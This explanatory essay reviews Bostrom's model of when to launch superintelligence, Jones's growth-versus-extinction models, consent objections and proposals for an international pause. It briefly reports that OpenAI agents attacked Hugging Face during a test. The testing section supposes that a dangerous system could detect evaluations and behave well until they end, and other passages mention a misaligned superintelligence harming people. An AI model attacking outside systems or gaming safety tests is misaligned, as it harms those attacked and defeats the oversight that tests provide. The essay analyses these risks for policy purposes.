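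The older person is not obviously worse off, though, because the younger one has had less life so far and might feel cheated by an early death. Bostrom answers with a case in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He thinks the 10-year-old does not have a stronger claim to it just because they have lived for less time. He finds it more plausible to look at how many years people have left, or at how long their whole lives will be.

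In rich countries, people now around 80 may have the shortest expected total lifespan, because children can expect decades of medical progress and centenarians have already outlived most people. Giving priority to those with shorter lives would then favour an earlier launch, though high infant mortality in poor countries makes the answer less clear there.

Another possibility is that years beyond about 70 add little to the value of a person's life. A 30-year-old who would reach 70 anyway would then gain little from living longer, so only a better quality of life could justify a risk. The threshold would be 50% if life became twice as good and zero if it stayed the same.

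Bostrom thinks this idea seems attractive mainly because old age now often brings illness, loneliness and pain. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The study is good evidence that people in their eighties still value their lives, but much weaker evidence about whether people would be bored after 800 years.

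### Economic growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones models advanced AI whose main benefit is higher incomes. In his simplest version, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of human extinction. An imaginary planner decides how many years to use it before switching it off, aiming for the highest expected well-being for everyone.

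The planner has to compare the value of income with the value of life. American government agencies value a life at about 10 million dollars. For a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years, that is 250,000 dollars a year, while the average American consumes about 40,000 dollars' worth of goods and services a year. A year of life is therefore worth roughly six years of consumption. Jones calls this ratio v. If g is the growth rate and δ (delta) is the yearly risk of extinction, the planner should continue as long as:

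**δ × v ≤ g**

The left side is the expected loss of life from one more year of AI, and the right side is the gain in consumption. At the start, the loss is 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 and the gain is 0.10, so using the AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so v rises. The planner should stop using the AI when v reaches g/δ, which is 10 in this example.

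How soon that happens depends on curvature (γ), which measures how fast additional income loses value. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, and v rises so slowly that it reaches 10 only after 40 years of growth, when people are 55 times richer and the total risk of extinction is about 33%. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and the planner stops after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

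The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should stop when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, the planner should never start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says he made up both risks to illustrate the model, so the 33% is not an estimate of how dangerous AI is or how much risk people should accept.

Poorer people should accept more risk in this model too, because additional income is worth more to them. With γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should want to use the AI for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11%, while someone who consumes twice the average should refuse to use it. These figures assume that everyone's income grows at the same rate. If most of the gains went to people who were already rich, the benefits would be smaller than in the model, but everyone would still face the risk.

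### What longer lives add

In a second version of the model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single chance that launching AI kills everyone. Without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, either growth rises to 10% a year or incomes immediately become infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. He calculates the highest acceptable risk for each case, first with the death rate unchanged and then with it cut to 0.5%.

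| Curvature of income | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite income, same death rate | Infinite income, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, someone would refuse an 8% risk in return for infinite wealth because well-being has an upper limit. If a year at today's average income is worth 6 units, a year with infinite income is worth only 7. People whose income would otherwise stay the same should therefore accept a risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide half of the benefit anyway, which lowers the threshold to about 7%. Jones (2025) makes the same point less formally in his slides, observing that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television.

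A lower death rate is different because it can directly offset the risk of dying from AI. Jones's planner discounts the future by 1% a year in addition to the death rate. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% reduces the total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more even if incomes stay the same. That alone justifies a risk of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. Most of the 26.5% and 29% in the table therefore comes from longer life.

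Jones and Bostrom disagree less than their figures of 25% and 97% suggest. If the death rate fell as far as Bostrom assumes, from 2.5% a year to 0.07%, a planner with Jones's 1% discount rate would accept a risk of up to 69% even without any growth in income. Most of the gap comes from expectations about medicine and from discounting.

Jones's planner also counts people who will be born later, whom a strict person-affecting view excludes. But the table would be the same for a planner who counted only existing people and discounted their future by 1% a year, because births have the same effect in Jones's formula as a lower discount rate.

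By these thresholds, the researchers' mean risk estimate of 18% is acceptable if AI halves death rates, but far too high if AI brings only wealth and curvature is 2 or more. The case for taking the risk therefore depends mostly on medical advances, and new treatments may take years to test.

Both models also treat a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's own risk is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the thresholds.

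### Paying to reduce the risk

A person who would accept a 25% risk should still prefer a 5% risk if reducing the risk is cheap enough. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer.

If a life is worth 10 million dollars, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars. Average American income is about 85,000 dollars a year, so the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's income to avoid that risk. For comparison, Americans lost about 4% of a year's economic output during the Covid-19 pandemic while trying to limit a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%.

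Willingness to pay is not enough to justify spending, because the money also has to work. Jones shows that the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies:

**s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when people spend 1% more on safety. The value of life is again a multiple of yearly consumption, but it now covers all of a person's remaining years, so it is about 180. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of only 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of their income on safety.

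Jones's main estimate is much higher because he assumes that spending reduces the risk more effectively. He assumes that it can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. When he varies the assumptions at random, the best amount averages above 8% of output, and spending at least 1% is worthwhile in most cases. In other cases the best amount is zero, mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

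Nobody has good evidence about how effective such spending would be, so we should have little confidence in the exact percentages. The conclusion that people should spend at least 1% is more reliable, because it holds under most of the assumptions Jones tries and depends only on the lives of people who already exist. A selfish person who wants to live to see the benefits of superintelligence also has good reason to pay for safety.

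### Consent

A heart patient decides whether to have an operation, and the patient's family survives if it goes wrong. Launching superintelligence would risk everyone's lives at once, including those of people who had refused. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

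A defender of the surgery analogy could reply that a ban also imposes something on people who disagree. If most people vote against a launch, someone dying of cancer loses a chance of survival that they might have gladly taken. This loss is real, but it does not make the two cases equal. Most people think it is harder to justify putting someone in new danger than failing to rescue them from an existing one.

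Häggström also doubts that people want what Bostrom's model assumes. He imagines asking an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He doesn't expect them to say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and thinks they would more likely find the question absurd. Many people also consider it wrong to pursue immortality, sometimes for religious reasons, and might count a 1,400-year life as a harm.

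Häggström calls it paternalism to argue that these people are confused and would choose the longer life if they thought clearly. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects using it to justify a 95% risk of killing everyone for a chance at very long lives.

His guess about the average person does not come from a survey, and people often answer unfamiliar questions about probability poorly. Still, the guess does show that a rise in life expectancy alone does not establish that people would agree to a launch.

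### Children and the survival of humanity

People also care about what happens to others. Bostrom considers an old woman who would benefit from an immediate launch but prefers to wait for the sake of her grandchildren, who have much longer to live. He points out that young people also love their parents and grandparents, which gives them a reason to want an earlier launch. He expects these concerns to roughly cancel out.

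They cancel only among people alive now. Many parents also want their children to have children, and many people without children want humanity to continue. These are the wishes of existing people, so someone with a person-affecting view can count them without giving weight to the interests of future generations.

The effect on the threshold depends on how strong the wish is. Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as K additional years of their own life, and is sure that humanity will survive without superintelligence. Launching is then better for them if:

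**(1 − x) × (1,400 + K) > 40 + K**

The threshold falls from 97% to 94% if K is 40, to 57% if K is 1,000, and to 12% if K is 10,000. Few people could say which number is right for them, but someone who expects to live 1,400 years and would still give their life to save humanity must have a K of at least 1,400.

Bostrom replied to objections like these in an online discussion of his paper. He agreed that people have such preferences, but thought that the wish for the world not to end needed separate analysis. He also argued that governments come closer to benefiting their existing citizens than to benefiting all possible future people equally. They spend far more on services for the present population than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, and they often leave debts to later generations.

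His critics answered that governments do plan for future people, since rules for nuclear waste cover hundreds of years. Both sides can be right. Low spending suggests that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but it doesn't show that they would be indifferent to human extinction as long as they lived well until it happened.

### What the model counts as failure

In Bostrom's model, x is the probability that AI kills everyone, which can be lower than the probability of misalignment because a misaligned superintelligence might spare some or all people. If misalignment had a 60% chance and would kill half the population, each person's average risk of death would be 30%. Bostrom therefore thinks that the highest tolerable probability of misalignment could be above 97%, perhaps even 100%. Thompson makes a related criticism of Jones's models, which assume that a misaligned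 superintelligence will harm people and leave out its incentives.

Bostrom's model gives immediate death a value of zero and includes nothing worse, but a failure might leave survivors in conditions worse than death. A superintelligence that obeyed a few cruel owners, for example, could keep everyone else alive in permanent servitude. If failure meant a life as bad as a 1,400-year life would be good, launching would be worthwhile only if (1 − x) × 1,400 − x × 1,400 were greater than 40. The highest acceptable probability of failure, x, would then be about 49% instead of 97%.

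### Is 97% an acceptable risk?

Bostrom's figure is the level of risk at which people would have the same number of years left on average with or without a launch, if his assumptions are correct. He does not claim that this much risk is justified, and he states at the end of the paper that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. In the online discussion, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can learn something by working out what each part implies.

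Häggström calls this kind of qualification a "deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for what he chooses to publish first, and he fears that policymakers will use the paper to justify rushing ahead. Some of the paper's wording makes that easier. According to the abstract, the models suggest that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", and a hurried reader could easily miss that this holds only for certain values and assumptions about medicine.

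Even a risk below the threshold can be a bad one to take if waiting would reduce it. For someone with 40 years left, a launch that offers a 50% chance of 1,400 years might be better than no launch at all, but accepting it would still be foolish if five years of safety work would reduce the risk to 10%.

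## Would waiting improve the average?

Someone who decides against launching superintelligence this year can still launch it in ten years, perhaps at a much lower risk, so the choice is often about when and how to launch. But in the meantime, people continue to die and humanity stays exposed to other dangers.

### A rule for when to launch

Let p be the transition risk and m the yearly background risk. Suppose safety research lowers p at a rate r, so that r = 10% removes about a tenth of the remaining transition risk each year. Suppose also that all that matters is whether people live to see a safe launch.

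Another year of waiting makes the launch safer by r × p. It also costs m × (1 − p), because people may die during the year and miss a launch that would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger than the cost. The best moment to launch is when the two are equal, which happens when:

**p = m / (m + r)**

Suppose the transition risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Someone with 40 years left on average has a yearly risk of death of about 2.5%. At the start, waiting a year raises that person's chance of surviving the transition by 5 percentage points because the transition is safer, and lowers it by 1.25 points because they might die first. As the transition risk falls, the gain from waiting shrinks and the loss grows, until both are 2 points when the risk reaches 20%, after about 9 years.

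If the goal is humanity's survival, m is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If m is 0.1%, the best time for the transition is after about 39 years, when the transition risk has fallen to about 1%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the risk or how likely extinction is without superintelligence.

| Time of launch | Transition risk | Chance that a person alive today sees a safe launch | Chance that humanity reaches one |
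|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| In 9 years | 20% | 64% | 79% |
| In 39 years | 1% | 37% | 95% |

A launch in 39 years gives humanity its best chance, but gives the average person a worse chance than an immediate launch would. A government might choose yet another date. If it believed that its country had a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, and that superintelligence would remove the danger, it would want to launch at a risk of about 9%.

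Bostrom describes an earlier model by Binder (2021), in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. "Safety" here must mean the chance that a launch succeeds, 1 − p. That chance grows at a proportional rate of r × p / (1 − p) a year, and setting this equal to m gives the same rule as above. Reading Binder's condition as r = m would be a mistake, because with r at 10% and m at 0.1%, people would have to wait forever, however small the remaining risk.

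If safety research makes no progress, r is zero and p = m/m = 100%, so under the rule people should launch at any risk short of certain death. This strange result occurs because the rule gives no value to the years people live without superintelligence.

### Counting the years before the launch

Bostrom counts those years too. With the same yearly death rates as in his simplest model, m0 = 1/40 before the launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after it, life expectancy is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to:

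**p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)**

With no safety progress, this gives the earlier threshold of 97%. The table shows the results for other rates of progress if the risk starts at 50%. The middle column and the 5% row come from applying his formula.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
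| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is very slow, many people die during the wait, which adds little safety. If it is very fast, the risk soon becomes too small to justify waiting longer. The longest waits occur when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. For example, if it starts at 99% and falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait is 58 years.

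One figure in Bostrom's table appears wrong. For a risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, he gives a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for a risk of 80%, but his formula gives about 31.4 years.

In *The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom) of up to 97% is "acceptable"*, an online discussion of the paper, a critic objects that the risk is often still very high at the best launch date. If the risk starts at 50% and progress is 5% a year, people would launch while the risk was still 32%, because this gives them a life expectancy of 774 years.

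Waiting a century instead would reduce the risk to about 0.3%. But at a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, only about 8% of the people alive today would still be alive, and average life expectancy would drop to about 151 years. The real share of survivors would be even lower, because death rates rise as people age. The long wait is therefore very bad for existing people, though very good from the perspective of anyone who cares mainly about humanity's survival.

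The critic also compares gambling with everyone's life to killing a large share of humanity for certain so that the rest can prosper. The critic argues that the certain killing is plainly horrible, and that the gamble is worse if anything besides the interests of existing people matters. This gives people who would reject the certain killing a reason to reject a model that treats the two as equal, though it doesn't show an error in the mathematics.

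### Impatience can delay or hasten a launch

A 3% discount rate sharply lowers the highest acceptable risk and lengthens the best wait before launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, people who count every year equally should launch at once, while those who use a 3% discount rate should wait 29 years.

The effect can reverse if superintelligence would also make life better. The table shows how long Bostrom finds it best to wait if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

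| Discount rate | Life equally good after launch | Life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

A higher discount rate lengthens the wait if life after the launch is only as good as before, because most of the benefit is then extra years centuries from now, which impatient people care little about. If life becomes twice as good, part of the benefit starts on the day of the launch, so a higher discount rate can shorten the wait. It still lengthens the wait when the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 1% a year.

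Caution about gambling with one's life has a smaller effect. With life twice as good and a 3% discount rate, the utility curvature of 0.26 from the previous section lengthens the best wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. The risk at launch is still 20.6% after that wait.

### A short pause once AGI exists

So far, safety research has progressed at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it will go much faster once researchers have a system that is ready to launch. Until then, they can study only weaker systems, and they don't know which design will lead to AGI. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He calls this burst of progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as researchers solve the easier problems.

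In one of his scenarios, most of the benefit of a pause comes early. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years (about three and a half months), 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. A risk of 20% would fall to about 14% in the first period, to about 10% by the end of the second, and only to about 8% after five more years.

The next table shows the best length for a pause after AGI becomes available. In the lower two rows, the risk also falls by 5% a year before AGI becomes available. All the figures assume that life becomes twice as good, that the discount rate is 3% and that the curvature is 0.26.

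| When AGI becomes available | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

A system can still be dangerous after a short pause. If the risk is 50% when AGI becomes available, it is about 26% at the end of the 1.3 years. People launch at that point because further research would reduce the risk too slowly to make up for the deaths and the delay.

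In this model, reaching AGI sooner can also help, because the fastest safety progress starts only then. Bostrom summarises the strategy of building AGI quickly and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AGI is five years away and the risk is 20%, the best plan would be to build it at once and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years.

The argument could fail in three ways. Having the real system might teach researchers less than Bostrom expects, especially about how it would behave once nobody could stop it. The developers who reach AGI first might be unable to pause, because in a fast race their rivals may be only a few months behind. And the system might cause a catastrophe during the pause, before anyone decides to launch it, a risk that Bostrom's model leaves out. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during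 a test.

He does consider what happens if the world becomes more or less dangerous once AGI is possible. Both of these examples assume AGI is available now. If death rates doubled during the pause, perhaps because weaker AI systems had spread new biological weapons, the best pause at a starting risk of 80% would shrink from 6.3 years to 2.6. If medicine instead cut death rates to 1/1,400 before the launch, the best pause at a starting risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5%.

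Preserving the dead could also reduce the harm of waiting. In the discussion of his paper, Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics, the freezing of bodies for possible revival, would be a good reason to delay. He thinks present methods have a reasonable chance of being good enough, but almost nobody uses them. If everybody did, and a fifth of the people who died could be revived, the yearly risk of permanent death would fall from 2.5% to 2%. Under the simple rule at the start of this section, the wait would then grow from about 9 years to 11.

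### Launching when the tests go well

Developers who fix a date in advance can't use what they learn while they wait, so Bostrom also models a policy that depends on test results. When AGI becomes available, its risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the developers consider each equally likely. They run a new test each time safety work removes another 20% of the remaining risk. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk at the time, so a system with a risk of 80% fails 80% of the time.

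Before any test, the average of the seven risks is 50%. After one pass it falls to about 20%, because the dangerous systems would probably have failed, and after a second pass it falls to about 12%. If the system fails the first test, the average rises to about 80%. These averages leave out the improvements made between tests. Such tests can identify a terrible system quickly, but they are poor at distinguishing a risk of 10% from one of 20%.

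If AGI is available now, the best policy leads to an average pause of 1.4 years for systems with an initial risk of 1%, 4.9 years for those at 50%, and 8.9 years for those at 99%. The developers don't know which kind they have, but they launch the safer ones earlier because those pass more tests.

Testing can make the launch later and safer or earlier and riskier, depending on the scenario. In one scenario, where AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, where AGI is available now, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off on average in both cases. In the second, they benefit because they no longer wait for a system that is probably safe.

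This works only if dangerous systems tend to fail the tests. A dangerous system would pass if it recognised the test and behaved well until it was over. If every system passed every test, the average would stay at 50%. Bostrom also points out that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### What a delay keeps open

Option value is the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information. Extinction destroys all of it, while people who wait can usually still launch the AGI later.

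Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and five years of research would show which. At a 3% discount rate, 40 remaining years are again worth about 18.2 today, and 1,400 about 32.6.

| Choice | Value in today's years |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 16.3 |
| Never launch | 18.2 |
| Wait five years, then launch only if the risk is 10% | 22.4 |

Waiting is the best choice even though launching immediately would be worse than never launching. But information has option value only if it could change the decision. If people counted every year of life equally, they would launch whatever the research showed, even at a 90% risk. Waiting five years would then lower their life expectancy from 700 years to about 622.

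Delay is also partly irreversible. At present death rates, about 310 million people would die during a five-year delay, and a later launch would not help them. Society may also lose the ability or the will to resume development after a pause.

Bostrom suggests two ways this could happen without anyone planning it. People tend to put off frightening things, like a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps deciding to jump in a minute later. Or the decision may always rest with people who are neither very old nor very ill and would personally gain from waiting a few more decades. By then, others of that age will be in charge and have the same reason to wait.

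In his timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching at once gives people 700 years of life on average, and waiting 9.4 years gives them about 910. If the pause became permanent, they would have only 40. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of a permanent pause is below about 24%. That limit applies to people who want to maximise their own years of life. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, a permanent pause might be much less of a loss.

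### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists many other ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one. If nobody heeds calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, people may stop believing the warnings. Badly written rules could produce paperwork without reducing the danger. The campaign could also radicalise some supporters, or provoke AI companies into uniting against it and sidelining safety researchers.

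These are good reasons to tie a pause to specific evidence, such as a failed safety test, rather than to a general feeling that AI is moving too fast. They are weaker reasons to oppose any pause, because every campaign for safety rules can fail or provoke its opponents. Bostrom adds that even a failed one might lead to more money for safety research.

A more serious problem is that the work may move elsewhere. If careful developers stop, careless ones may take the lead. Countries may cheat on an agreement or accuse each other of cheating, and an exemption for national security could move the research into military programmes with less public oversight. The push for a pause could intensify the race by convincing governments that the technology is decisive.

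The most detailed answer is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They agree that a pause by one country would achieve little, and estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They therefore propose a halt that would start with the United States and China and extend to every country.

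The agreement would cap the computation used to train an AI system at 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what developers used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Training that used more than 10^22 operations would need approval and monitoring. To enforce these limits, governments would track the specialised chips that large-scale training requires. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful type of AI chip, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so the rule would not affect ordinary computers.

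Such a system would make cheating harder because frontier training needs thousands of chips, which few companies make. It would also cover governments, so it would deal with the military exemption if governments actually let inspectors into their facilities.

Bostrom also worries about an "overhang". If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, ending it could cause a sudden jump in capability that is more dangerous than steady progress. In the extreme case, people could eventually build superintelligence on home computers. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This would slow the overhang's growth, but tracking chips does not stop companies from making more of them.

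The restrictions would also bring another danger on Bostrom's list, a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. Counting chips in large buildings threatens freedom much less than controlling what scientists may study, but the proposal requires both. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposal creates some paths to authoritarian rule, though they expect a race to superintelligence would create more. They also accept that it would give up useful AI capabilities, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Bostrom fears that a recession could make people more hostile to each other.

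Some of these dangers depend on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. That also means the delay would be very short. A treaty could delay development for decades, but it is also more likely to become permanent, since no country would be left to continue the work. An agreement between the United States and China to stop their largest training runs for a fixed period would partly avoid both problems, though the period may be too short.

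### How long should the world wait?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks self-improving AI systems will probably not cause an intelligence explosion, according to a summary by the interviewer Robert Wiblin. He still favours a moratorium on superintelligence, because faster progress could be dangerous even without an explosion. He also thinks an agreement between the United States and China is more plausible than people assume. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful about the near future and write that the political will does not yet exist.

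They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Bostrom would answer that people who refuse a nuclear plant are not already dying of something that only the plant could cure. A strict safety standard must account for the deaths it fails to prevent, but his answer again raises the problem of consent.

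Other people accept the danger and still want to continue. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes how AI could go wrong through misalignment, misuse, concentrated power and lost jobs, but insists that developers have to keep advancing its capabilities. Häggström finds this reckless without the consent of the people it endangers. His criticism does not cover Amodei's later essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (2026), so it is a poor guide to what Amodei favours now.

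People who support a pause disagree about when it should start. Bostrom would pause once AGI exists, because he expects a year of research to achieve the most at that point. Scher and colleagues would stop before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research, because such a system could lead to superintelligence within months or a few years. They also expect chips to spread and become harder to track, so a government that plans to pause later might no longer be able to.

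Bostrom's late pause requires a period in which developers have AGI, remain in control of it and can hold off on using it. If that period lasts a year or more, pausing early wastes some of the best time for safety research. If it lasts only a few weeks, an early pause may be the only one available.

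## How does the answer change when future generations count?

Most of the calculations so far count only people who are already alive. The impersonal view also counts people who might exist in the future. On this view, extinction would end about eight billion lives and prevent every life that could have followed. If the future could hold many times more people than the present, their interests may determine whether superintelligence does more good than harm on average.

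People who accept the impersonal view still disagree about how much the number of people matters. On the total view, the value of a world is the sum of everyone's well-being, so settling a second planet with the same number of equally happy people doubles it. On an average view, the second planet adds nothing, because average well-being stays the same. The largest estimates of what is at stake come from the total view.

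### The cost of delay and the cost of failure

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives the universe could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, has about 10^13 stars. With very advanced technology, each star might power 10^42 computing operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take 10^17 operations a second. The stars could then run 10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38 minds at once. If each mind lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses roughly 10^29 possible lives. If only biological people count, with ten billion around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

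Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these figures seem to favour developing the technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could bring settlement forward by only years or decades. Suppose the good future would last a billion years, with every year equally valuable. One year of delay would lose a billionth of its value. Cutting the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point would save a hundredth of its value, as much as ten million years of delay would lose.

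By the same arithmetic, delaying superintelligence by ten years is worthwhile if it lowers the total risk, including the risk during the wait, by more than a millionth of a percentage point. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk, which is a million times worse than losing the decade. On this view, the only serious drawback of waiting is the chance that humanity never reaches a safe launch.

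The argument holds only if people value the distant future almost as much as the present. Bostrom thinks it can still hold with some discounting, but the rate has to be low. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a ten-year delay makes the whole future about 9.5% less valuable. If the chance of success is now 50%, the delay would have to raise it above 55% to be worthwhile.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence now with launching it later. The comparison with never launching it depends on how much of the future people could reach without it. Let extinction be worth 0 and success with superintelligence 100. If humanity would otherwise stay on Earth and achieve a future worth 1, the break-even risk of extinction is 99%, higher than the 97% in Bostrom's simplest person-affecting model. If people could settle the stars anyway, more slowly, and achieve 90, the break-even risk is 10%. Counting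 future generations can therefore justify more risk or less than counting only people alive today.

### Is the future really so valuable?

A long future is valuable only if humanity survives. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows that a high risk of extinction makes the expected future surprisingly short. He accepts the total view and the expected-value rule, as Bostrom does, so people who share those assumptions can't reject his argument on those grounds.

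In his simplest model, each century is worth v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

**v × (1 − r) / r**

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only 0.8/0.2 = 4 centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

In this model, halving this century's risk adds half a century's worth of value, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The larger cut saves more lives this century, but humanity still faces a 20% risk in every later century. Someone who thinks humanity is in great danger therefore can't assume that a little extra safety now would secure millions of years of survival.

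Reducing the risk today is much more valuable if humanity is living through a short "time of perils", after which the risk becomes very low. The table gives Thorstad's values, in centuries, for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

| Later risk per century | Dangerous period of 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
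| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 3.0 |

(The paper's text gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but its formula and table give 16.)

Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far or so soon. He finds little explanation of how humanity would become wiser, as some people hope it will. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that new technology causes more of the danger than consumption does, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, equipment that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

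Thorstad leaves out the possibility that superintelligence itself could end the time of perils. If it permanently cut the risk from 20% a century to 0.1%, the future would be worth 999 centuries instead of 4. Launching would then be better than never launching at any transition risk below about 99.6%. If the risk stayed at 20% a century and life became no better, no transition risk would be worth taking. Thorstad's pessimism therefore weakens the case for measures that help for only one century, but strengthens the case for anything that would make humanity permanently safer.

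*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) also criticises a later estimate by Bostrom, who assumed that a billion people could live on Earth for a billion years, or 10^16 lives in total. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. But the cut has to apply to the total risk over the whole billion years, so it would have to leave humanity with at least a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long. That would require a risk below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20% per century.

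Population estimates may also be too high. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill calculated that the Milky Way could support 10^36 future lives. Thorstad lowers the expected number to 4 × 10^25 if the risk is 20% a century. That is still enormous, but people may never fill the space available to them. Birth rates are falling in most countries, and if they settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Thorstad warns that such long projections are uncertain.

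Thorstad also leaves out digital minds, which matter when the subject is superintelligence. If machines can be conscious, birth rates don't limit how many conscious machines there could be. A projection of 30 billion people might therefore be fairly accurate for a future without superintelligence but far too low for a future with it. In that case, Thorstad's low estimate makes the possible gain from superintelligence larger, not smaller.

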